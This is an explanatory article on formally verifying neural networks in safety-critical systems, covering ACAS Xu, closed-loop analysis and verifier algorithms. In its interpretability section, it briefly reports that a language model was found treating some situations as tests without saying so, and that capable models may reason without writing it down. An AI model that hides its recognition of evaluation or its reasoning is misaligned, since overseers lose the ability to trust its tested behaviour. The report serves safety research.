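# Formal verification and engineering assurance of systems that contain learned components

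## What is a learning-enabled system, and what does it mean to verify one?

A learning-enabled system is an engineered system, such as an aircraft, car, robot or software service, in which at least one part got its behaviour from training on data rather than from rules a programmer wrote. That part, called the learned component, is usually a neural network. Formal verification uses mathematical proof to show that a system meets a precise statement of what it must or must not do. Engineers have proved such statements about conventional chips and programs for decades. They can do this only in part for learned components, so they also use testing, statistics, safeguards that act while the system runs, and written safety arguments. All of this work together is called engineering assurance.

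People mostly train a component when they cannot write the rule down. Vanderbilt University's *Assurance-based Learning-enabled Cyber-Physical Systems (ALC)*, a research project on autonomous vehicles, starts from this difficulty. The vehicles must handle very uncertain surroundings, and it is hard to design an algorithm that is correct in every situation, so engineers collect data and train a general-purpose component instead. However, the data cannot cover every situation either. DARPA's *Assured Autonomy*, a programme of the US defence research agency, uses the term "learning-enabled component" broadly enough to include image classifiers, control policies and learned models of how a machine moves.

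### A collision-avoidance network

ACAS Xu is a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. It takes seven inputs, including the distance and direction of the other aircraft and the speeds of both, and issues one of five advisories: clear of conflict (no manoeuvre), or a weak or strong turn to the left or right. Its designers first computed the advisories offline and stored them in a table. According to *Reluplex* (2017), an early paper on proving properties of neural networks, the table takes up more than 2 gigabytes, a concern for certified avionics hardware, so researchers trained 45 small networks that could replace it and take up less than 3 megabytes. The rest of the system is conventional: the sensors, the controls that carry out a turn, and the logic that picks one of the 45 networks based on the previous advisory and the time left until the aircraft lose vertical separation.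 The networks were an early prototype, and verification researchers have used them as a test case ever since.

Each one is a feedforward network, meaning that numbers pass in one direction through a series of layers made up of units. A unit multiplies each number from the previous layer by a weight, adds the products and a constant (the bias) to get a sum z, and passes on max(0, z), which is z if z is positive and zero otherwise. This type of unit is called a rectified linear unit, or ReLU. In the ACAS Xu networks, six layers of 50 such units turn five input numbers into five scores, one per advisory, and the advisory with the lowest score is selected. Each network computes its scores using only weighted sums and maxima, and has about 13,000 weights and biases.

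Training sets those 13,000 numbers. The procedure runs the network on examples with known answers (here, scores from the table), measures the error, adjusts every weight slightly to reduce it, and repeats this many times. The result fits the examples well, but training gives no reason for the value of any individual weight. By contrast, an engineer can check any entry in the table. The networks also produce scores at every point between the entries, including points for which nobody has worked out the right advisory.

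### Proof and testing

Dutertre, Rushby and colleagues give a small example from ordinary software in *Formal Verification and Automated Testing for Diagnostic and Monitoring Systems*. A program divides by z + 2, where z = 3x + 6y − 1 and x and y can be any integers. Running it on a few thousand pairs without a failure would not prove that the divisor is nonzero for the other pairs. A one-line proof covers all of the infinitely many pairs. Since z + 2 equals 3(x + 2y) + 1, it always leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 3, while zero leaves no remainder, so the divisor is never zero.

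If x and y are real numbers, the property is false, since x = −1/3 and y = 0 make the divisor zero. So the proof holds for a model of the program in which the variables are integers, and it applies to the program that actually runs only as far as the model matches it. Formal verification covers every permitted input, whereas testing only samples them, but it always does so in a model.

Testing a sample of inputs gives only weak evidence that a network with continuous inputs has no faults. Engineers had tested the collision-avoidance system in 1.5 million simulated encounters before anyone tried to prove properties of its networks, and *Reluplex* points out that such testing cannot show the absence of faults. Trying 100 values for each of a network's five inputs would take ten billion runs, and a fault could still lie between the tested points.

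### The general form of the question

Liu, Strong and colleagues (2019), in *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks*, a survey of the field, write the basic question like this:

for all x in X, f(x) is in Y.

Here f is the network, X is the set of permitted inputs and Y is the set of acceptable outputs. X and Y together make up the specification. A counterexample is an input in X whose output falls outside Y, and one is enough to refute the claim. The textbook *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) gives a very small example, in which f(x) = x, X is the numbers from 0.9 to 1.1, and the output must be at least 1. Tests at 1, 1.05 and 1.1 all pass, but 0.99 is a counterexample.

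Many different properties fit this form. One is local robustness around a particular input x₀, such as a photograph that the network labels correctly. X contains every input within a distance ε of x₀, and Y contains every output in which the same label still has the highest score. If distance means the largest change in any single input value, X is a box, so all the pixels may change at once, each by up to ε. A proof of local robustness shows that no input in X changes the label, but it doesn't cover inputs just outside X or near other photographs.

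A bound on an output is simpler still. In one of the ACAS Xu properties in *Reluplex*, X is the set of encounters in which the intruder is at least about 55,948 feet away and flies at no more than 60 feet per second, while the aircraft itself flies at 1,145 feet per second or more. Y is the set of outputs in which the score for "clear of conflict" is at most 1,500. Low scores are good, so the property limits how badly the no-manoeuvre option can rate when the intruder is slow and far away.

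Monotonicity takes a little more work to express. A network that estimates a car's stopping distance should never give a shorter distance for a higher speed, other things being equal. This compares two runs of the same network, so x has to stand for a pair of inputs that differ only in speed, f for the network applied to both, and Y for the pairs of outputs in which the faster car needs at least as much road. Until recently the standard file format for verification questions could not express this directly. *VNN-LIB 2.0* (Roy, Antony and colleagues, 2026) explains that the old version assumed one network with one input and one output, so people merged several copies of a network into a single file and verified something slightly different from what they deployed. The new version allows several applications of the same network. All three kinds of question arise in practice. A Collins benchmark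 for aircraft equipment has robustness, monotonicity and output-range properties, according to the report on the field's annual contest, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026).

### Sound and complete verifiers

A verifier is a program that tries to prove or refute such a claim. It is sound if it never declares a false property proved, and complete if, given enough time, it settles every question put to it. (Usage varies at the edges. *Solving Probabilistic Verification Problems of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound* (2024) counts it as part of soundness that every counterexample is genuine, while Liu and colleagues file that under completeness.)

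Many verifiers are sound but give up completeness for speed. For example, a toy network from *Reluplex* has one input x and two ReLU units, which compute max(0, x) and max(0, −x). Its output is their sum, which equals the absolute value of x, so for x between −1 and 1 the output never exceeds 1. A fast verifier might bound each unit separately. Each lies between 0 and 1, so the verifier concludes that the sum lies between 0 and 2. This bound is correct but too loose to prove the limit of 1, because it ignores the fact that the two units are never positive together. The verifier therefore has to return "unknown". Bounding the output separately for negative and for positive x recovers the true limit, but takes two calculations instead of one. With 300 units, the number of cases can become enormous.

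An unsound verifier is much worse than an incomplete one, because people will rely on a proof but not on an answer of "unknown". The scoring in the 2026 competition reflects this, with 10 points for a correct result, 0 for no result, and −150 for an incorrect result.

### Three levels of claim

The questions so far all concern a network by itself. But nobody wants a collision-avoidance system for the sake of its scores. People want aircraft not to collide, and there are three quite different levels at which someone might claim that they won't:

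- the network alone, where the claim is about outputs for given inputs;
- the network in closed loop with a physical model, where each output changes the physical state that the network reads next, and the claim is about those states over time;
- the deployed system in the world, with real sensors, real pilots and other aircraft that do as they please.

*Verification Approaches for Learning-Enabled Autonomous Cyber–Physical Systems* (Tran and Xiang, 2020) surveys the first two as separate streams of research. ACAS Xu shows why they need to be kept separate.

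*Reluplex* contains a proof, for all 42 networks that the property covers, that if an intruder is directly ahead and approaching, "clear of conflict" does not get the best score, so the system will command a turn. The property covers intruders between 1,500 and 1,800 feet away, with the two aircraft flying at no less than 980 and 960 feet per second. They are therefore closing at more than 1,900 feet per second and will meet in under a second. A strong turn changes the heading by 3 degrees per second, which in that time moves the aircraft about 20 feet sideways. Even at the largest offset that the specification allows, the two then pass within 200 feet of each other. Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, count anything under 500 feet, with no vertical separation, as a near mid-air collision. So if the aircraft are at the same altitude,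 a near mid-air collision occurs whichever advisory the network gives. It is reasonable to want the property, and a network without it would be alarming, but a network can have it without preventing any near mid-air collisions.

Bak and Tran then analysed the closed loop. They assumed favourable conditions, with perfect sensors, advisories followed exactly and at once, and an intruder that flies in a straight line at constant speed. They worked backwards from near collisions to see whether any permitted starting position leads to one. Many do, and the search usually found a failure of the original networks in less than a minute. In the most worrying case, the intruder approaches from behind, the aircraft is already moving clear of its path, and the system turns the aircraft back into it. Bak and Tran could prove safety when they restricted the aircraft's own speed to between 1,000 and 1,200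 feet per second, though for a version of the system that rounds the aircraft's state to a grid before running the network.

They also checked how random simulation would have done under the same assumptions. In level flight, about 17 runs in every 1.5 million ended in a near collision. When the two aircraft were also closing vertically, the rate fell to 0.07 in every 1.5 million, or roughly one in 21 million, so 1.5 million such runs would most likely have found no near collisions.

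Proofs about the network alone can still help establish safety. Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer (2024), in *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic*, agree that such proofs cannot by themselves justify the safety of the controlled system, because they ignore the feedback. But if someone has already proved from the physics that any controller that keeps within certain limits is safe, those limits can serve as the specification, and a proof that the network respects them also shows that the loop is safe. The specification must come from an analysis of the loop, so a property that merely sounds sensible, like the one about an intruder straight ahead, is not enough.

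Extending a result from the closed loop to the real world is harder, because a proof holds only under its assumptions. Bak and Tran's negative result is stronger for their generous assumptions, since a system that fails even with perfect sensors has a real problem. A proof of safety under those assumptions would have been weaker evidence, because real intruders turn, pilots hesitate and sensors are noisy. *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2019) measures this kind of dependence. It proves two simplified collision-avoidance systems safe in closed loop, then relaxes the assumed limits on acceleration and turn rate until the guarantee fails, which gives the range of aircraft behaviour the proof covers.

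The mismatch can appear even in simulation. *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X* (2025), a study of highway driving, found a significant gap between the specification and the accompanying simulator. Such a gap can lead to unsafe behaviour even when the controller's proof is correct. The verified network can also differ from the deployed one, because verifiers often treat arithmetic as exact, whereas the deployed network rounds its numbers. *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) argues that verifying the theoretical network and verifying the deployed one are different problems.

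No proof can remove these gaps, because a proof can only cover a mathematical model of the world. Engineers can write down what the model assumes and look for violations. Dutertre and colleagues note that trials in the real environment can expose a false assumption that no amount of proof would reveal. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar argument about vehicles and robots that now contain large general-purpose AI models. It argues that even a formally verified property of an AI model gives practical assurance only once someone has connected it to the requirements of the whole system and to assumptions about its surroundings.

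## Why do opacity and unpredictability defeat ordinary safety engineering?

Engineers rarely prove conventional safety-critical software fully correct. They mainly check it piece by piece, tracing each part of the code to a requirement, reviewing the code, and measuring how much of it their tests have run. Standards such as DO-178C for aircraft software and ISO 26262 for cars build on these practices, which assume that someone wrote the program for reasons others can follow.

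### Tracing, review and coverage

Tracing starts from a high-level requirement, such as warning the crew if an aircraft is low and its landing gear is still up. Engineers refine this into low-level requirements, such as "if the gear is not locked and altitude is below 500 feet, set the warning flag". Under DO-178C, these must be precise enough to code from without further information. *Traceability of Deep Neural Networks* (Aravantinos and Diehl, 2018) explains that a trace can be as simple as a comment above a function giving the requirement's number. The links run in both directions. A requirement with no code suggests someone forgot to implement it, and code with no requirement may do something nobody asked for.

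For a network, this chain usually breaks at the low-level requirements. Aravantinos and Diehl argue that engineers train a network because they can't split a task like "recognise obstacles in a city" into steps precise enough to code. The code that runs the network doesn't supply those steps either, because it repeats the same few operations (multiply, add, take the maximum) for almost any task. The behaviour comes from the weights, and no particular weight in an ACAS Xu network corresponds to a requirement like "turn if an intruder is straight ahead".

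Aravantinos and Diehl attribute the problem more to the tasks people give networks than to the networks themselves. ACAS Xu partly supports this view, since its designers can at least compare each network with the original table of advisories.

One possible substitute is to trace requirements to the training data. But a requirement to recognise obstacles in cities applies equally to every picture in a dataset of city streets, so it doesn't explain why any particular picture is included. Aravantinos and Diehl therefore propose a "domain coverage model", which divides the setting into parts such as one-way streets and roundabouts and links each picture to a part. This gives a reason for including each picture, but it doesn't show what the network learned from it.

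Review fails for a simpler reason. Someone who reads the landing-gear code can notice that the programmer typed 50 feet instead of 500, but someone who reads a file of weights has no idea what any of them should be. No single value is right for a given position in the file, because the 50 units in a layer can swap places, along with their connections, in about 3 × 10⁶⁴ ways without changing what the network computes.

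Structural coverage is the share of a program's structural elements, such as statements or branches (the two outcomes of each if-statement), that the tests have exercised. In ordinary code a branch usually marks a case that the programmer had in mind, so a branch that no test has reached is an untested case. A single run of a ReLU network executes every statement. If max(0, z) is written as one if-statement shared by all the units, the same run will almost certainly take both branches, because z is positive for some units and negative for others. One test therefore gives full coverage but provides very little evidence about the network's behaviour.

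Researchers have adapted test coverage to neural networks, for instance by counting the units that the tests activate. Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems*, object that a unit lacks the clear meaning of a program variable, so such counts may not correlate with the properties being tested. They give an argument but no measurements, though a simple calculation also casts doubt on these counts. A handful of tests may switch each of 300 units both on and off. Those units could in principle combine in 2³⁰⁰ patterns, or about 10⁹⁰, although many of these can never occur.

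*Runway Sign Classifier* (2023), a case study of a network for runway signs, shows the difficulty in practice. It goes through the objectives of DO-178C for level C, the middle of the standard's five levels of rigour. The study says that directly identifying the requirements that arise from the network's own design is "practically infeasible", and it leaves out structural coverage because the usual measures are not representative. *Framework for Certification of AI-Based Systems* (2023) likewise says the process breaks down where requirements no longer lead to explicit lines of code. Regulators are developing substitutes, including separate checks on the data, the training and the finished model.

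### What is missing when a network is opaque

An ACAS Xu network is opaque even though every weight is in a file. A verifier can compute with all the weights, and *Reluplex* proved properties of these networks without explaining any of them. But engineers can't explain why the network behaves as it does, so they have no reason to expect the same behaviour on inputs they haven't checked.

Suppose a program calculates a car's braking distance as v²/2a, where v is the speed and a the deceleration. A reader who recognises the formula from physics has good reason to trust it at untested speeds and knows that it needs a different value of a on ice. Now suppose a ReLU network has learned the same relationship from measurements up to 70 mph and fits them perfectly. Far enough beyond the data, its output must follow a straight line, because it consists only of weighted sums and maxima, while the true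 distance keeps curving upwards. If the straight line begins at 70 mph and continues the slope there, the network's answer is 5% too short at 90 mph and 25% too short at 140 mph, although its results up to 70 mph give no sign of a problem.

Interpretability research tries to supply the missing account, now mostly for large language models. Anthropic's interpretability team long aimed to explain such models fully by breaking them into understandable parts. Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that over the past year the team has shifted towards work likely to help AI safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is a concern that more capable models do more reasoning without writing it down, so people who read only the output may miss problems. Google DeepMind's team had described a similar move away from ambitious reverse-engineering a year earlier,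 in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025).

Partial accounts have become more useful. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train one copy of a language model to describe in words the numbers inside the original, and a second copy to rebuild the numbers from the description. In pre-release checks on Claude Opus 4.6, this method revealed signs that the model was treating some situations as tests without saying so. The training rewards accurate rebuilding but doesn't directly reward faithful descriptions, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues corroborated their findings by other means. Such a description can alert an engineer to a problem, but it can't replace a requirement traced to code.

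Some researchers are much more optimistic. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (Cammarata, 2026), an essay from the interpretability company Goodfire, argues that researchers misread early evidence that networks mix unrelated concepts within single units. From preliminary audits of the language model Qwen3-32B, Cammarata estimates that about 90% of "neuron poles" (roughly, the positive and negative sides of a unit's output) have one main job, and that only 2–4% are not yet understood. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, by the blogger testingthewaters (2026), summarises a second Goodfire study, which found that removing the weakest 92% of unit activations raised a model's prediction error by only 2.9%. This suggests that fairly few units matter for any given input.

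Cammarata calls his view a working hypothesis. If it is correct, it would help anyone investigating a failure, but it would still fall well short of conventional assurance. In a million-line program, 2–4% would be 20,000 to 40,000 lines that nobody could explain. An engineer who knows each unit's main function also can't be sure what the units will do together on a new input.

### Why behaviour is hard to predict

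A trained network normally gives the same output for the same input. It is unpredictable in that engineers can't foresee what it will do when the input changes slightly, when its surroundings change, or after it learns something new.

Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry (2016), in *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence*, point out that changes too small for a person to notice can make a network misclassify an image. In a simplified example, a colour image of 1,000 by 600 pixels contains 1.8 million numbers, and a unit in the network gives each one a weight of either 0.001 or −0.001. Suppose someone changes every number by 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1, which is barely visible. If every change goes in the direction that raises the unit's weighted sum, the sum rises by 1.8 million × 0.001 × 0.01 = 18. If the directions are random, the changes mostly cancel out and the sum typically moves by about 0.013.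 A tester who adds random noise would therefore conclude that the unit is very stable, even though a chosen change of the same size moves the sum over a thousand times further.

Ordinary programs can change their output just as abruptly, as the landing-gear warning does when it switches on between 500 and 499 feet. But that threshold is written in the code, so engineers know to test on both sides of it. In a neural network, they have to search for the inputs where a decision flips, which is why so much verification research concerns local robustness.

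A shift in operating conditions can make an unchanged component less safe. Bensalem and colleagues define a classifier's error as the total probability, in operation, of the inputs it gets wrong. For example, suppose a pedestrian detector fails on 1% of daytime images and 20% of night images. If 5% of its work is at night, its overall error is 0.95 × 1% + 0.05 × 20%, or about 2%. In a fleet that does half its driving at night, the same detector has an error of 10.5%, even though the original test report was accurate for the original fleet.

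Further training can reduce only part of this error. Bensalem and colleagues split it into the gap between the trained network and the best network with the same architecture, the gap between that network and the best possible classifier, and the error that remains because the right answer is uncertain, as when two people label the same image differently. All three depend on how often each input occurs, so a team that has reduced the error for one set of conditions may have to reduce it again for another.

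Components that keep learning after approval also outgrow the proofs made about them. A proof about an ACAS Xu network covers one set of 13,000 parameter values, so it no longer applies once an update changes some of them. Seshia and colleagues conclude that verification must either allow in advance for what the component may later learn or run again as it changes. Freezing the parameters avoids this but leaves the component unable to adapt when conditions shift. Many teams freeze each version and retrain for the next, so the evidence for each version stays valid for that version, but every release needs new evidence.

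### The specification problem

Even a perfect verifier needs a specification. For a pedestrian detector, this would be "for every image that shows a pedestrian, the network reports one". To check this, the verifier needs a formula over the 1.8 million numbers in each image that defines which images show a pedestrian. The formula would have to accept someone half hidden behind a van or pushing a bicycle, and reject a statue or a life-size poster. Nobody knows how to write such a formula, and anyone who did could use it as the detector instead of training a network.

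Local robustness avoids the definition only by starting from a photograph that a person has already labelled. A labelled dataset is also a kind of specification, and Bensalem and colleagues quote the slogan "data is the new specification", but it gives the right answer only for the finite set of images it contains. Engineers can also specify an error rate, which Bensalem and colleagues consider relatively straightforward for object detection. An error rate limits how often the detector fails, without specifying the right answer for every image, so it depends on the operating conditions just described.

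Seshia and colleagues suggest requiring instead that the car as a whole keep a minimum distance from every object while it is moving. This requirement is easy to write down and doesn't mention images. But proving it requires connecting distances on the road to pixels in the camera image, and researchers have found only partial ways to do that.

### Which of the 2016 challenges remain

*Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* begins with what a verifier needs: a model of the system, a model of its environment and a property to check. From these requirements Seshia and colleagues derive five challenges:

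- modelling the environment;
- writing the specification;
- modelling components that learn;
- building computational tools that can train, test and verify at the necessary scale;
- designing systems that are correct by construction, so that verification is part of the design from the start.

The tools have improved most. *Reluplex* came out a year after the paper first appeared, and verification researchers now hold an annual competition. *Formal Methods for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Newcomb and Ochoa, 2026) reviews 46 studies from 2020 to mid-2025 and sorts them into eight families of methods. It lists scaling to large and complex models as a persistent gap, so this challenge is partly met.

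Learned components are also easier to model when they are small networks with frozen weights, because the verifier can use the network itself as the model. Components that change are harder to model, and *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues, 2026) still calls for incremental methods that would spare engineers from repeating all their verification work. The report grew out of a June 2024 workshop, so some of its judgements may be older than its date suggests, but Newcomb and Ochoa's review gives little reason to think that the main gaps have closed since.

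Modeling the environment remains a serious obstacle. Seshia and colleagues warned that a model that permits too many behaviors produces many false alarms. If other cars may do anything, one of them can always swerve into yours, and the verifier will report a crash whatever your car does. If the model excludes things real drivers do, the proof won't apply to real traffic. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* describes an underwater vehicle that follows pipes using sonar. Its engineers verified properties of the networks that interpret the sonar images and of parts of the closed loop, but uncertainty about the environment and the vehicle's limited view of it remain open problems.

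Specification has progressed least. The workshop's participants still want new languages for stating what a correct perception component does, and they cite "be polite and let people pass when culturally appropriate" as a property that is hard to define. Correct-by-construction design has made some progress, with methods that build logical constraints into training or restrict what a learning controller may do. But Newcomb and Ochoa still count integration with training and limited real-world validation among the gaps.

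Machine learning was not central to eight of the workshop's eleven case studies, and in a ninth, on the inspection of nuclear facilities, the sector's requirements restricted its use. This is probably partly because the organisers come from research communities that have long worked on hand-written decision rules. But it is also consistent with engineers keeping learned components out of the parts of a system where they need the strongest evidence.

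## How can a property of a trained network be proved?

Before 2017, programs that proved properties of neural networks could handle networks with about 20 hidden units. *Reluplex* raised the limit to the 300 units of an ACAS Xu network. Newer verifiers are far faster, but ReLU units cause the same difficulty for all of them.

A unit is active if its weighted sum z is positive, and inactive if z is negative. Fixing which units are active reduces the whole network to weighted sums. The search for a counterexample is then a linear program, meaning a search for numbers that satisfy a list of linear equations and inequalities. Computers routinely solve linear programs with thousands of variables. But 300 units have up to 2³⁰⁰ combinations of active and inactive, and verification methods differ mainly in how they avoid trying most of them.

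### Splitting into cases

Reluplex extends the simplex method, a standard way to solve linear programs. The simplex method starts from provisional values and repeatedly changes those that break a constraint. Reluplex gives each unit two variables, one for its summed input and one for its output, and temporarily allows the two values to violate the unit's activation function.

Suppose a toy network outputs max(0, x) + max(0, −x), and the program must determine whether the output can reach 0.5 when x lies between 0 and 1. Every variable starts at zero. The program sets the network's output to 0.5, so one of the units, say the one that computes max(0, x), has to output 0.5. That unit's input is still 0, so the program raises it to 0.5, which makes x equal 0.5 too. The other unit now receives −0.5 and correctly outputs 0. Every constraint holds, so the program has found an answer, x = 0.5, without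 splitting into cases.

Often the repairs don't settle down like this. After five repairs to the same unit, Reluplex splits the problem into two cases, one with the unit active and one with it inactive. Each split also narrows the possible range of other variables, and after splits on about 10% of the units, the narrower ranges often decided all the rest. If Reluplex has made eight nested splits and finds a contradiction that came from the fifth, it can drop the last three at once. NeuralSAT, a current verifier that Ladner and colleagues describe, takes this further with a technique from logic solvers. It records the combination of choices that led to a contradiction so that it never tries that combination again.

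*Reluplex* reports results for ten properties of the ACAS Xu networks, including these:

| Property | Networks | Result | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow, distant intruder: the score for "clear of conflict" stays below a limit | 45 | proved for 41, no answer for 4 | 110 hours |
| Slow, distant intruder: "clear of conflict" is never the worst-rated advisory | 36 | false for 35, proved for 1 | 23 hours |
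| Intruder directly ahead: never "clear of conflict" (two properties) | 42 each | proved for all | 11 hours |
| Intruder near and approaching from the left: "strong right" | 1 | proved | 5 hours |
| Large vertical separation: never a strong turn | 1 | no answer | – |
| Large vertical separation after "weak left": "clear of conflict" or "weak left" again | 1 | false | 11 hours |

The other three properties each concern a single network, and the proofs took between 5.5 and 50 hours. The 35 failures in the second row were acceptable because the networks are strongly biased towards repeating their previous advisory, even when the intruder is far away. The failure in the last row was a real fault. The network disagreed with the original table of advisories, as simulations had already suggested, and the remedy was to retrain the network.

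General-purpose solvers did much worse than Reluplex. On eight simpler questions with a four-hour limit, four constraint solvers each answered at most two. Gurobi, a commercial optimiser, answered three within about a second each and ran out of time on the rest, apparently whenever it had to split into cases. Reluplex answered all eight in at most 93 seconds each.

Proof time depends heavily on the size of the input region. Around one test point, proving local robustness took 6 seconds when each input could change by 0.01 and four hours when it could change by 0.1. A larger region leaves more units that could be active or inactive, and each of them can double the number of cases. In exact arithmetic the method is sound and complete, but the program rounds its numbers.

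### Why no known method is fast on every network

*Reluplex* also argues that the general problem is NP-complete. A problem is in NP if someone can quickly check a proposed solution. Here the proposed solution is a counterexample, which anyone can check by running the network on it. A problem in NP is NP-complete if a fast algorithm for it would give a fast algorithm for every other problem in NP, including many scheduling and routing problems that people have worked on for decades.

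The argument translates a well-known NP-complete problem, 3-SAT, into a question about a network. A 3-SAT problem has variables that are true or false, and a list of clauses such as "A or B or not C", each with three terms. The task is to find values that make every clause true. Write 1 for true and 0 for false, so that "not A" becomes 1 − A. A single ReLU unit can then evaluate a clause with terms p, q and r:

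1 − max(0, 1 − p − q − r).

The result for each clause is 1 if at least one of its three terms is 1, and 0 if all three are 0. The network adds up the results for all m clauses, so its output reaches m exactly when every clause is true. A verifier that could always decide quickly whether the output can reach m would therefore solve 3-SAT quickly.

A network's inputs need not be 0 or 1, so the original proof adds a small extra piece for each input that is meant to rule out values in between. Sälzer and Lange (2022) showed in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks* that every number from 0 to 1 passes this check. For example, no assignment of true and false satisfies all eight possible clauses on three variables, one for each choice of signs. But if every input is ½, the terms of each clause add up to 1.5, so each clause counts as true and the network gives the wrong answer. Sälzer and Lange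 repaired the proof with two ReLU units that compute |x − ½| − ½, which is zero only when x is 0 or 1, and required this to be zero for every input.

Sälzer and Lange also filled a gap in the other half of the proof. A counterexample is quick to check only if its numbers are short enough to write down, and *Reluplex* doesn't show that they are. Sälzer and Lange propose checking a list of which units are active instead. Given that list, the remaining problem is a linear program, so if any counterexample exists, there is also one of manageable length.

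The result therefore stands, and the problem is NP-complete even for networks with one hidden layer and one output. But if the number of ReLU units is bounded, the problem can be solved in polynomial time however many weights there are. Verification is slow because of the undecided units, which could be either active or inactive for the inputs being checked. NP-completeness also describes only the worst case, and trained networks are usually easier to verify than networks designed to encode logic puzzles. In the ACAS Xu runs, Reluplex never needed more than about 70 nested splits, although each network has 300 ReLU units.

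### Mixed-integer programming

A mixed-integer program is a linear program in which some of the variables must be whole numbers. Optimisation companies have spent decades developing solvers for such programs, so an obvious idea is to translate the network into a mixed-integer program and use one of these solvers for the search.

Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, translate one unit as follows. Suppose the sum z lies between known limits l and u, with l negative and u positive, and call the output y. Add a variable a that must be 0 or 1, and require

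y ≥ 0,  y ≥ z,  y ≤ u·a,  y ≤ z − l(1 − a).

If a = 1, the last condition becomes y ≤ z. Together with y ≥ z this gives y = z, and y ≥ 0 ensures that z isn't negative. If a = 0, the third condition becomes y ≤ 0, so y = 0, and y ≥ z ensures that z isn't positive. The last condition is then y ≤ z − l, which holds anyway because z is at least l. So the four conditions describe the ReLU exactly, and a solver that runs to the end is sound and complete, apart from rounding errors.

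The limits l and u determine which units need a whole-number variable. A unit is always active if l is at least 0, and always inactive if u is at most 0. In either case the unit is stable and needs no such variable. Tjeng and colleagues first compute rough limits by simple arithmetic, then compute better ones only for units not yet shown to be stable. Their method ran two to three orders of magnitude faster than Reluplex and handled networks with over 100,000 units, because a small change to an image leaves most units stable. In one test they computed the limits as if the image could change completely. The average number of cases per image rose from about 2 to about 650, and the time rose from 3.5 seconds to 58.

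The solver doesn't start by trying both values of each a. It first lets a be any fraction between 0 and 1, which turns the problem into an ordinary linear program, and branches only if that isn't enough to settle the question. Allowing fractions loosens the description of each unit in a way that nearly all later methods share. On a graph of y against z, the ReLU is flat at zero from z = l to z = 0 and then rises to the point (u, u). Since it only ever bends upwards, it can't go above the straight line that joins its two end points, (l, 0) and (u, u). That line rises by u over a distance of u − l, so

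y ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l).

The four conditions lead to the same line. The third gives a ≥ y/u, and putting this into the last one gives y ≤ z − l + l·y/u, which rearranges to the formula above. With a fractional a, a unit may therefore take any value in the triangle between the ReLU and this line. Tighter limits shrink the triangle, so they help even for a unit that stays undecided. In the worst case, the solver still has to try both values of a for every undecided unit.

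### Passing sets through the network

A different approach is to work out which outputs are possible, by taking the whole set of permitted inputs and passing it through one layer at a time. A small example shows the problem with doing this crudely. Two inputs x₁ and x₂ lie between −1 and 1, the output is

y = max(0, x₁ + x₂) + max(0, x₁ − x₂),

and the claim is that y never exceeds 2.5.

The crudest set gives each number its own interval. Both sums lie between −2 and 2, so each unit outputs a value between 0 and 2, and y is at most 4. This bound is correct but too loose to prove the claim. For y to reach 4, x₂ would have to be 1 in the first sum and −1 in the second, which is impossible, but separate intervals don't capture the fact that both sums use the same x₂.

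A zonotope keeps such a record. It is a set in which every quantity equals a fixed centre plus multiples of some shared symbols, each of which can be anything from −1 to 1. Call the inputs e₁ and e₂, so that the sums are e₁ + e₂ and e₁ − e₂. A ReLU isn't linear, but between −2 and 2 its output always lies in the band between the parallel lines z/2 and z/2 + 1, so the zonotope uses the middle of the band and a new symbol for the position within it. The two units then pass on

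½(e₁ + e₂) + ½ + ½e₃ and ½(e₁ − e₂) + ½ + ½e₄.

Adding these cancels e₂ and leaves 1 + e₁ + ½e₃ + ½e₄, which is at most 3. This bound is better than 4 but still not enough.

The verifiers CORA, from the Technical University of Munich, and PyRAT, from the French research institute CEA-List, both rely mainly on zonotopes. One pass is sound but incomplete because each undecided unit adds a new symbol and some slack, which grows as later layers build on it. Both tools therefore also split the problem into smaller parts.

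Star sets can be exact. A star set also consists of a centre plus multiples of some variables, but linear inequalities can restrict those variables, so the set can have any flat-sided convex shape. At an undecided unit, the verifier cuts the star along z = 0 and applies the matching half of the ReLU to each part. This adds no slack, so the method is sound and complete for ReLU networks, but the number of stars can double at every undecided unit. NNV, a tool from Vanderbilt University, can compute the complete set of counterexamples with the exact version, which other methods don't usually provide. Its quicker version allows some slack to avoid cutting, and is sound but incomplete. Another star-set tool, nnenum from Stony Brook University, combines several levels of approximation and is still complete.

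### Linear bounds

CROWN, a method on which most of the fastest verifiers now build, starts at the output and works back to the inputs instead of carrying a set forward. It keeps only a linear formula guaranteed to lie above (or below) the true output.

In the example, l = −2 and u = 2 for both units, so the upper line is 2(z + 2)/4 = z/2 + 1. Replacing each unit by its line gives

y ≤ (x₁ + x₂)/2 + 1 + (x₁ − x₂)/2 + 1 = x₁ + 2.

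Since x₁ is at most 1, y is at most 3. This is the same bound the zonotope gives, and it fails to prove the claim for the same reason.

Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*, explain how the procedure continues through many layers. To find an upper limit, the verifier checks the sign of each last-hidden-layer unit's weight in the formula. It replaces the unit with its upper line if the weight is positive, because a larger value raises the formula, and with a lower line if the weight is negative. The verifier then writes each z as a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs, collects terms, and repeats the process until only the inputs remain. Finally, it picks the corner of the input box where the formula is largest. This procedure takes about as much computation as one backward pass in training. The verifier also needs l and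 u for each hidden unit, which it can find by treating that unit as the output.

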